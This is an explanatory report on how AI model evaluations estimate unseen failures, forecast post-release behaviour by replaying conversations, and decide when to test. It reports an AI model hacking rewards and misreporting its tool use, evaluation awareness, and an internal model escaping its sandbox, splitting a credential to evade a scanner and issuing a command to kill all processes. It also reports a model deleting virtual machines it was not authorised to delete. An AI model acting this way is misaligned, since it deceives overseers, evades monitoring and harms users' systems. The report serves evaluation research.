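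When a search finds no failures, no failure type has been seen exactly once, so the estimate is zero even if the search tested almost nothing. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) addresses this problem in software testing by counting new behaviour of any kind, harmful or not. It studies fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on millions of randomly altered inputs to see whether the program crashes. Each input takes some path through the program's code. If no path so far has led to a crash, only a new path can, so the chance that the next input causes a crash is no greater than the chance that it takes a new path.

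Böhme demonstrated this on a widely used program for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which put the chance that the next input would take a new path at about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, the program had not crashed, only 95 such paths remained, and the chance had fallen to about 8 in 10 million. A tester could use these figures to decide whether another day of fuzzing was worthwhile. Without them, the tester would have only the time since the last new path, which is a poor guide because it can change by a factor of thousands within seconds.

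*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes this as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error. The bound covers only inputs the fuzzer could generate and errors the checking software could detect. Evaluators of language models could apply the same reasoning by sorting all of a model's behaviour into types, not just its failures. A fuzzer can record the exact path through a program, but people or other models have to decide whether two conversations show the same behaviour. If they filed all of Marten's work under "reconciled a ledger", a deletion would not count as new behaviour, and the bound would not cover it.

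Results from situations that evaluators have seen only once or twice also deserve some doubt. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing estimate to machine-learning systems by setting a minimum number of examples for each situation and estimating how often real use will involve situations with fewer. If only two of Marten's test jobs had a deadline, evaluators would know that such jobs exist but very little about how Marten handles them.

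Later work on fuzzing has found that the basic estimate can be too high or too low. It assumes that the sampling process stays the same, but most modern fuzzers learn from what they find and concentrate on promising inputs. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) explains that the chance of discovering a particular error then rises during the search. An estimate that relies on the earlier, less focused part could therefore be too low. Red-teamers and automated auditors also follow up on whatever looks odd, so evaluators should expect the same problem.

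Estimates can be too high when discoveries arrive together. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a program in which the 100th input enters a large new area of code. The number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, which raises the usual estimate from 0.04 to more than 10, an impossible value for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reach at least one such element. Three of the 100 do, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, the corrected method's typical error was one-fifth that of the usual estimate.

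The same correction would matter in a search of transcripts. If the 12 types of failure seen once had all come from four conversations, the chance that the next transcript would show a new type would be about 4/2,000, or 0.2%, instead of 0.6%.

Estimates of the total number of things to find have done worse. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, examined week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs. For 31 of the programs, they could not identify a point at which the fuzzers would stop reaching new code. Statistical estimates predicted such points, but the fuzzers passed them. Evaluators who believe they have found nearly everything in a language model should be at least as cautious, since a model's possible conversations are much harder to sort and count than a program's branches.

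### Comparing two teams

Ecologists can estimate an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Evaluators can use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the total number of hazards by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If the second team was equally good at finding the others, its 15 hazards would be half of the total, which would be 30. The teams have found 25 different hazards between them, so that would leave 5 unfound.

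The general formula multiplies the two teams' totals and divides by the overlap, which gives 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 hazards. With numbers this small, a slight change in the overlap changes the estimate a lot. An overlap of 12 would have given 25 hazards, with 2 unseen, and an overlap of 8 would have given between 37 and 38, with about 10 unseen. The estimate also depends on someone's judgment of whether two differently worded reports describe the same hazard.

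The more serious weakness is that both teams may miss the same hazards. Suppose a model has 60 hazards, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each of the 20 obvious ones but only a 5% chance of finding each of the 40 obscure ones. On average, each team will find 18 obvious hazards and 2 obscure ones, and about 16 hazards will appear on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 25, so the teams would conclude that they had missed one or two hazards when they had missed about 36. Their lists overlap so much because the obvious hazards are easy to find, but the overlap looks like evidence of a thorough search.

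Software engineers saw this effect when they tried to make systems safer by having separate teams write the same program. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and they fail independently, a system that takes their majority vote should fail on about 3 inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini discuss one explanation, which is that some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too.

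Besides facing the same difficult problem, teams of evaluators often have similar training, read the same reports and use the same tools. Two automated auditors may even run on the same model. Teams with different backgrounds share fewer blind spots, but if they search entirely different areas, few hazards will appear on both lists and the formula will give a total that is too high. The estimate is most useful when both teams search the whole system with different methods. Even then, it is safer to treat it as a minimum.

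### Planted flaws and severity

Researchers who plant flaws in a model, as in the auditing experiments with hidden objectives, know how many flaws there are to find. If searchers find 14 of 20 planted flaws, their detection rate is 70%. If they also find 21 real hazards, the same rate would imply about 30 in all, with about 9 not yet found.

A detection rate also helps a developer interpret a search that finds nothing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has a hidden objective, and a search with a 70% detection rate finds none. The chance that an objective exists but the search missed it is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, and the chance that there was nothing to find is 50%. The developer should now put the probability of a hidden objective at 15/65, or about 23%. If the search detects hidden objectives only 13% of the time, as a single run by one automated investigator did,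 a clean result lowers the probability only from 50% to about 47%.

These calculations assume that natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. Researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of, and they usually make them definite enough to confirm that they are there. Natural flaws may be of a kind nobody has thought of, and may also be vaguer or rarer. If searchers found 30% of natural flaws instead of 70%, the same 21 discoveries would imply 70 flaws, with 49 still unfound.

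None of these estimates measures severity. The five hazards that two teams missed could all be date-formatting errors, or one could be a way to get past every safeguard against biological weapons. Good–Turing gives 0.6% in either case because it counts types of failure regardless of their effects. Evaluators could estimate severe hazards separately, but they usually find too few for this to work. If each of two teams finds one severe hazard and they are different, the capture–recapture formula divides by zero.

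## Replaying real conversations to predict behaviour after release

Researchers can make a test resemble real use by starting from real conversations. In deployment simulation, which OpenAI proposed in June 2026, they take conversations that people have already had with one model and have the next model write the last reply. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

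### The five steps

Suppose OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4 while its customers are using GPT-5.2.

1. Researchers draw conversations at random from recent use of GPT-5.2, remove details that identify the users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
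4. The researchers add any important discoveries to their list, fix the instructions for the grader (a model that labels each reply), and count. If 20 replies in 100,000 contain a false claim about a tool, they forecast that rate for GPT-5.4.
5. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compare the results with the forecast.

The open-ended search in the third step and the measurement in the fourth use the same replies, so researchers who discover a new fault can immediately estimate its frequency without writing scenarios to provoke it. The fifth step can show that the developer's predictions were wrong, which few evaluations do. But the method does not determine how high a rate is acceptable, so a developer would still need a pass threshold.

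Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate and sexual material, and nine cover the model's conduct, such as claiming to have finished work it has not done. They regenerated only one reply per conversation, so they could not see how users would have responded to it. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

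### How the forecasts compared with real use

Williams and colleagues first tried to predict whether a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and that OpenAI already used in launch decisions. Both methods covered nine categories of disallowed content across three releases, or 27 cases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

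Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the scores could not show a change. In the other 14 cases, where real rates changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, both little better than chance.

The researchers could identify the 13 large changes only after release, so before then a developer has only the simulation's forecasts. Based on the rates in the paper's appendix, the simulation forecast at least a 1.5-fold change in 12 of the 27 cases, and the direction was right in 10 of those. In one of the two misses, the simulated rate of help with violent crime fell by more than half between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but the real rate rose by about a quarter.

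OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale between forecast and actual rates, across 60 combinations of category and release. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of just under 0.9 for the simulation, and also for assuming that rates would stay the same as GPT-5.2's.

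The study's main planned test also used that assumption as its baseline, and the simulation did not beat it on average. The table shows some of the results, in replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
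| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

To score a forecast p against an actual rate k, the researchers used the penalty

−k ln p − (1 − k) ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p equals k. The simulation had the smaller penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly larger. The same proportional error costs more for a common behaviour than for a rare one, so the poor forecast for fabricated facts weighed heavily. Without that category, the simulation would have had the better average.

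Assuming no change is hard to beat when most rates barely move, but developers can never use it to anticipate an increase. The simulation came closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. It predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It did not predict that replies encouraging emotional reliance would more than double, which matters because OpenAI has no capability threshold for that hazard.

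Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026. They improved the simulation after the model came out and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore blind and a fair test of the method, but OpenAI did not have them when it decided to release the model.

The team later corrected two errors in the figures for the comparison methods. In the corrected analysis, the simulation beat Challenging Prompts on average at estimating GPT-5.4's rates, with a p-value of 0.047, compared with 0.13 for the original March forecasts. The team says this result should not count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

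To find the source of the errors, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Apart from chance, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated setting, and this explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect setting, the worst forecast would still have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the setting caused errors mainly because they generated replies with different software from that used to serve users. They have since fixed this mismatch.

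### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers call this calculator hacking and classify it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. They knew of no other significant new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT conversations over the period.

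Williams and colleagues report that an automated audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have revealed calculator hacking before release. This shows that replayed conversations can expose a fault that the previous model did not have. But the team ran the audit after the release, when it already knew about the behaviour. Calculator hacking was also the most frequent kind of misaligned behaviour the team measured in GPT-5.1, so the audit had many examples to find. The researchers call the result limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

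They then underestimated the same behaviour in GPT-5.4, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 35.2. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's actual rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported no calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had changed the simulation considerably by then, but the earlier error is a reason to wait for the real figures.

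The researchers also audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour, without knowing in advance what they would find. They found none, and concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, and they assumed that the audit would recognise anything that appeared at least 10 times.

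A related experiment in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggests this assumption may be optimistic. It tested a different tool, a monitor that looks for misbehaviour by coding agents inside the company and rates its severity from 0 to 4. Researchers removed the description of each known type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a type nobody had described. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at least 2, but rated fewer than half at level 3. Staff mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they would have missed many of these. OpenAI said it was developing further stages to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings.

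### Whether a model can tell that it is in a simulation

A model has fewer clues that it is being tested when the conversation came from a real user. To measure this, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified 98.9–100% of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, depending on the test, compared with 5.12% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones.

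The copy seemed to rely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it misjudged were mostly ones in which people were trying out the model informally or asking for help with schoolwork. The researchers also looked for reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want. This appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of simulated ones, and 0.84% to 76% of test transcripts, depending on the group of tests.

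These figures are good evidence that replaying conversations removes most of the obvious clues. But they come from an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues a conversation in which its predecessor wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect the difference in style.

Evaluation awareness was slightly lower in the simulation than in real use, which is odd if the two are equivalent. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter suggested that models suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and that this happens less often in simulations that don't simulate tools.

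A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety group, found GPT-5.6 Sol much less likely than GPT-5.5 to say that it was being tested. OpenAI cautioned that this was not necessarily good news.

### Agents that use tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading and changing files and sending network requests. Researchers usually can't recreate everything those tools had access to at the time. If they connected an unreleased model to live systems instead, it could do the damage they were trying to predict.

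Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could consult the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and tried to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these extra resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Guessing would give 50%.

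A convincing response can still be wrong, and the original transcript is less useful when the new model approaches the task differently from the old one. But when the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, it misbehaved at close to its real rates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Sol itself was the judge and chose the simulated version only 42% of the time.

Even so, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for Sol. OpenAI forecast that Sol would rarely take actions that users would strongly object to, but would do so more often than GPT-5.5. Its monitoring of employees' real use showed an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol could not find them, it chose three others without asking and shut down the work running on them. Some of the replayed tasks came from employees already working with an earlier version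 of Sol, so the model was already in some use before the forecast was made.

### Rare failures and new uses

OpenAI says the simulations in its study could not be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault can easily fall below that limit. The hypothetical model Marten deletes entries in one ledger job out of 5,000, so if one conversation in 1,000 involved reconciling a ledger, the fault would appear once in 5 million conversations.

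The choice of conversations would also hide it. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with file attachments, and conversations from customers who connect their own software to a model. An accountancy firm's conversations could easily fall into one of these groups, and its ledgers would then never enter the sample.

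Researchers could look for rare failures by oversampling conversations likely to cause them, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, or by steering the model's replies. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) steers replies by blending the model's ordinary next-word probabilities with its probabilities when a prompt asks for the behaviour. This improved on an existing automated auditor in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, but someone must first name the behaviour.

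Neither approach helps if people use a new model for things they never asked of the old one. Old conversations contain few tasks that only a more capable model makes worth trying, and no requests involving a tool that did not yet exist. Rates in many categories also varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusted its models' standing instructions during those weeks, so changes in use may not explain all of this variation. Williams and colleagues still suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

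The forecasts also depend on the grader, which reads the model's reasoning for the conduct categories. That reasoning may reveal that a model knew a claim was false. If models stop writing down their intentions, the grader will miss some deception both before and after release. A forecast could then match the rate measured after release even though both were too low. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

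### Tests with public conversations

Outsiders cannot repeat the main study because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

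Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat forecasts and real rates. WildChat reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, but errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely related to tool use than in the rest. About two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that heavy users are overrepresented in WildChat.

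Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Anthropic's auditing tool Petri, the two rankings were almost identical. This is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios designed to test for serious misconduct, while WildChat consists mostly of everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday failures may predict serious ones, or may account for much of Petri's overall score. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using another OpenAI model as the judge produced nearly the same ranking, but that model could share the bias.

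Outside auditors usually test a model through its programming interface, not in the chatbot people use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites evidence that the same prompt can produce different answers in the two settings, partly because chatbots adapt to each user.

No outside group appears to have published a replication or detailed critique of deployment simulation. Press coverage such as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the successful results without mentioning that the simulation predicted no better than the assumption of no change. OpenAI has not yet repeated the full check. It made forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the forecasts with the outcomes. When it released GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-5.4 was still the only model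 for which it had published both blind forecasts and the outcomes.

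## When evaluations are run

An accurate forecast is of little use if it arrives after the developer has made its decision, as OpenAI's final forecasts for GPT-5.4 did. Evaluators can test a model at any time from the first weeks of training until the developer withdraws it. If they test early, the developer can still change almost anything, but the model will be different by the time people use it. Later tests use a model closer to the real product, but by then some harms are already possible.

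### What each stage allows

Developers can do some of the work before they have a model to test. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that developers tell the public or trusted partners when a training run will begin and end, how much computation it will use, and whether they expect the model to approach a risk threshold. Once training starts, there are five main times to test the model.

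| Moment | What evaluators can learn | What the developer can still change | Harms already possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | How abilities and bad habits are developing | Training data, rewards, and whether to continue | Theft of the weights; escape from the training environment |
| Before internal deployment | What a nearly finished model does with employees' tools | Further training, safeguards, employees' permissions | Theft; damage by a model that escapes during a test |
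| Before public release | How the product behaves with its filters in place | Filters, release date, some retraining | Misuse by staff; damage by the model inside the company |
| At each step of a staged release | What real users ask for; less common failures | Safeguards, and who gets access next | Misuse by the first users, and harm to them |
| After release | Rare failures, new uses, new attacks | Updates, or withdrawal if the weights are not public | Misuse and accidents at full scale |

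Training has become more dangerous as models have learned to use tools. In reinforcement learning (RL), a developer rewards a model for completing tasks, and a model that can run code may try to escape its sandbox, the sealed environment it works in. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses teams of its strongest models to attack the barriers and find gaps.

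A staged release provides more evidence, but it can harm the first users. If Marten's developer first gave the model to firms that together ran 500 ledger jobs a day, they would run 15,000 jobs in a month, enough for a 95% chance of at least one deletion. The developer would learn about the fault before most customers had the model, but only if somebody noticed the missing entry, and a real client's accounts would already be wrong.

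### METR's argument for earlier testing

Testing before public release makes sense for products that mainly endanger their customers, such as cars and toys. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that powerful AI models, by contrast, can harm the public while they are still inside the company.

An evaluation run just before deployment cannot prevent harm that happens during training or internal use. Once a developer has trained a model, someone can steal it by copying the files that hold its weights, and those files remain worth stealing even if the developer stops using the model. The developer therefore has to decide before training whether its security is good enough for the model it expects to get. Employees, who may have a powerful model to themselves for months, might misuse it. The model itself might also sabotage research, copy its own weights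 to an outside computer or persuade people to help it, possibly while still in training.

METR recommended that developers forecast what their models will be able to do, test them at least before widespread internal use, secure the weights, and monitor what models do inside the company. It also wanted them to disclose how they make these decisions and to protect whistleblowers. It still wanted them to test before release, which it considered probably necessary but not sufficient.

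The argument is most convincing for internal use, where an earlier test could change who gets access and with what permissions. The benefit against theft is less clear, since a test only shows how strong the developer's security needs to be. But a model tested partway through training may fail tasks that it will manage a month later, and testing a model that can break out of its sandbox is risky.

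METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies already typically scheduled evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. Internal use has received less attention. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework for the EU and California covers models deployed externally, but covers internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. By August the company had come closer to METR's position, accepting in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

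### OpenAI's pause of internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When a limited group of employees used the model under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured.

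In one internal test at OpenAI, the model worked on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging tool, but the competition's rules asked for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its work on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other competitors had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The leak did no obvious harm, but OpenAI could not undo it, and it came from a model the company had never released.

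In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When a scanner blocked it for using a login credential, it split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together later. A monitor that judged each action separately could easily have approved every step.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on these failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. It then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The misses included a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop. The command failed only because it timed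 out, and it might have been rated more severe if judged by what it could have done.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. Its own account does not give the number of failures before or after the changes. The episode supports METR's claim that a model can cause trouble outside a company before release, but it also shows the value of limited internal use as a test. The existing evaluations suited models that worked for shorter periods, and running those evaluations for longer would probably not have exposed these failures.

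### Safety cases for training runs

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed moving the decision even earlier, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a full safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing a model as well as deploying it. However, OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star". It doubts that arguments about AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models develop unexpected properties at each new level of capability.

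The main claim for Marten might be that another month of RL will not harm anyone outside the company. Its developer could argue that the sandbox has no route to the internet, that a monitor would detect an escape, and that staff could stop the run before the model did any damage. Each argument needs evidence, such as a record of failed break-out attempts by an equally capable model, or staff response times in drills. If engineers later connected the sandbox to a new service, the evidence would no longer support the claim about the sandbox, and the developer would have to reopen the case.

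A safety case can justify continuing to train a model that has crossed a capability threshold if the containment is strong enough. But a flaw in the argument can be easy to miss in a long document that is otherwise convincing, so a safety case needs a critical reader.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers following the guidelines should clean up training tasks that reward cheating and set limits on evaluation awareness, beyond which a run would be blocked. They should also keep records that a model cannot alter and use a monitor that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need separate arguments for internal deployment and public release.

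In November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that it required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. One outside group has negotiated access to safety case documentation, which suggests the documents exist. But OpenAI still writes the case and decides whether it is good enough. Its internal advisory group "may" review the decision.

### Periodic reports and trigger points

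A developer can also review all its models on a schedule, whether or not it is about to release one. Anthropic does this in its Risk Reports, including those of February and August 2026. METR has tried something similar across companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to the developer's most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically.

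Such reports cover models that may never be released, which a review tied to releases would miss. They can also come too late to affect a decision. In mid-October, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio was still reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August report. If a company starts using a much stronger model the day after a report, employees could work with it for months before the next report.

The EU's Code of Practice addresses this with trigger points, which are events, dates or amounts of computation at which a new evaluation is due. Measure 1.2, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies to run quick evaluations, which can be simple automated tests, at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. Companies choose their own trigger points but must describe and justify them. The full assessment is due at least before the model goes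 on the market, and Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after that.

Each kind of trigger misses something:

- Time: a test every three months is easy to plan and check, but a model can change a great deal between dates.
- Computation: OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework* called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. This catches growth during a large run, but a better scaffold can improve a model without any further training.
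- Capability: passing an easy proxy test can trigger a harder one, as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to do. The developer has to keep running the easy test to notice.
- Access: a review can be due before employees, selected customers or the public get the model, or before it gets a new tool. Somebody then has to decide which changes are big enough to count.

A sensible schedule combines different triggers, so that a test is due when any one of them is met. Some triggers are based on access, such as OpenAI's requirement for safety reviews before a model is used internally and before it is released.

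### How results go out of date

How often a developer should test depends on how fast its models are improving. If the length of task that the best model can complete doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

2^(t/d)

If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, in the six months between reviews. If a developer's best model could complete four-hour tasks at the last review, its best model could complete tasks of more than eleven hours just before the next review. Task length would grow about 1.7 times over a three-month interval and eight times over a year.

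A developer can also use its safety margin to work out how often to test. If the margin allows for a doubling in the length of tasks that models can handle, the developer should test every four months. If it allows for only 50% growth, the developer should test about every ten weeks. If evaluators need six weeks to run the tests and write them up, the best model may by then handle tasks about 27% longer than those in the report.

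A model's danger need not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks it can complete. A small increase can matter a great deal if it lets the model finish the last step of an attack, and a large one may make no difference to a hazard that depends on access to a laboratory. The growth in task length comes mostly from new models, since a released model's weights stay the same unless the developer trains it further.

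Results for a released model can go out of date when something around it changes. If Marten gains the ability to make payments, a missing ledger entry could hide a real transfer of money. Even if the model stays the same, a new standing instruction to finish every job by five o'clock would create the deadline pressure that makes it delete entries. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to revise its reports under the EU rules if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. It must also consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

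Sometimes evaluation results don't apply to the released model because an earlier version was tested. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early snapshots (checkpoints) of its models. This gives them more time, but a checkpoint may be less capable than the final version or behave differently. A later version can also be worse, which makes good results for an earlier one a poor guide. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to act without permission. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

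Evaluators can reduce the problem by exploring an early checkpoint at length and then rerunning their most important tests on the final version. OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of its o3 model, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025).

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can test earlier and more often if they work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught July's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the attack happened much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and that outsiders cannot examine these procedures by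 testing the model alone. Apollo hoped to do this work itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the point about procedures is hard to dispute.

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic was the first to do so. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined information, and METR can publicly object if it does.

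OpenAI named its four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the main arrangements, using the terms set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and those quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Developer | Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | The company's risks and practices | Six staff with employee-like access; publishes without approval |
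| Anthropic | SecureBio | Weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Limited access; needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest RL run | Sets its own priorities within agreed access |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of the company's alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff |
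| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to what it promised, but OpenAI's arrangements do not. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR story, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilot does not fulfil the September promise.

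The restriction most relevant to timing is in Transluce's agreement. Its staff can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind of model that METR was worried about in 2025, but they cannot publish results about such models. The board's safety committee will receive the full report.

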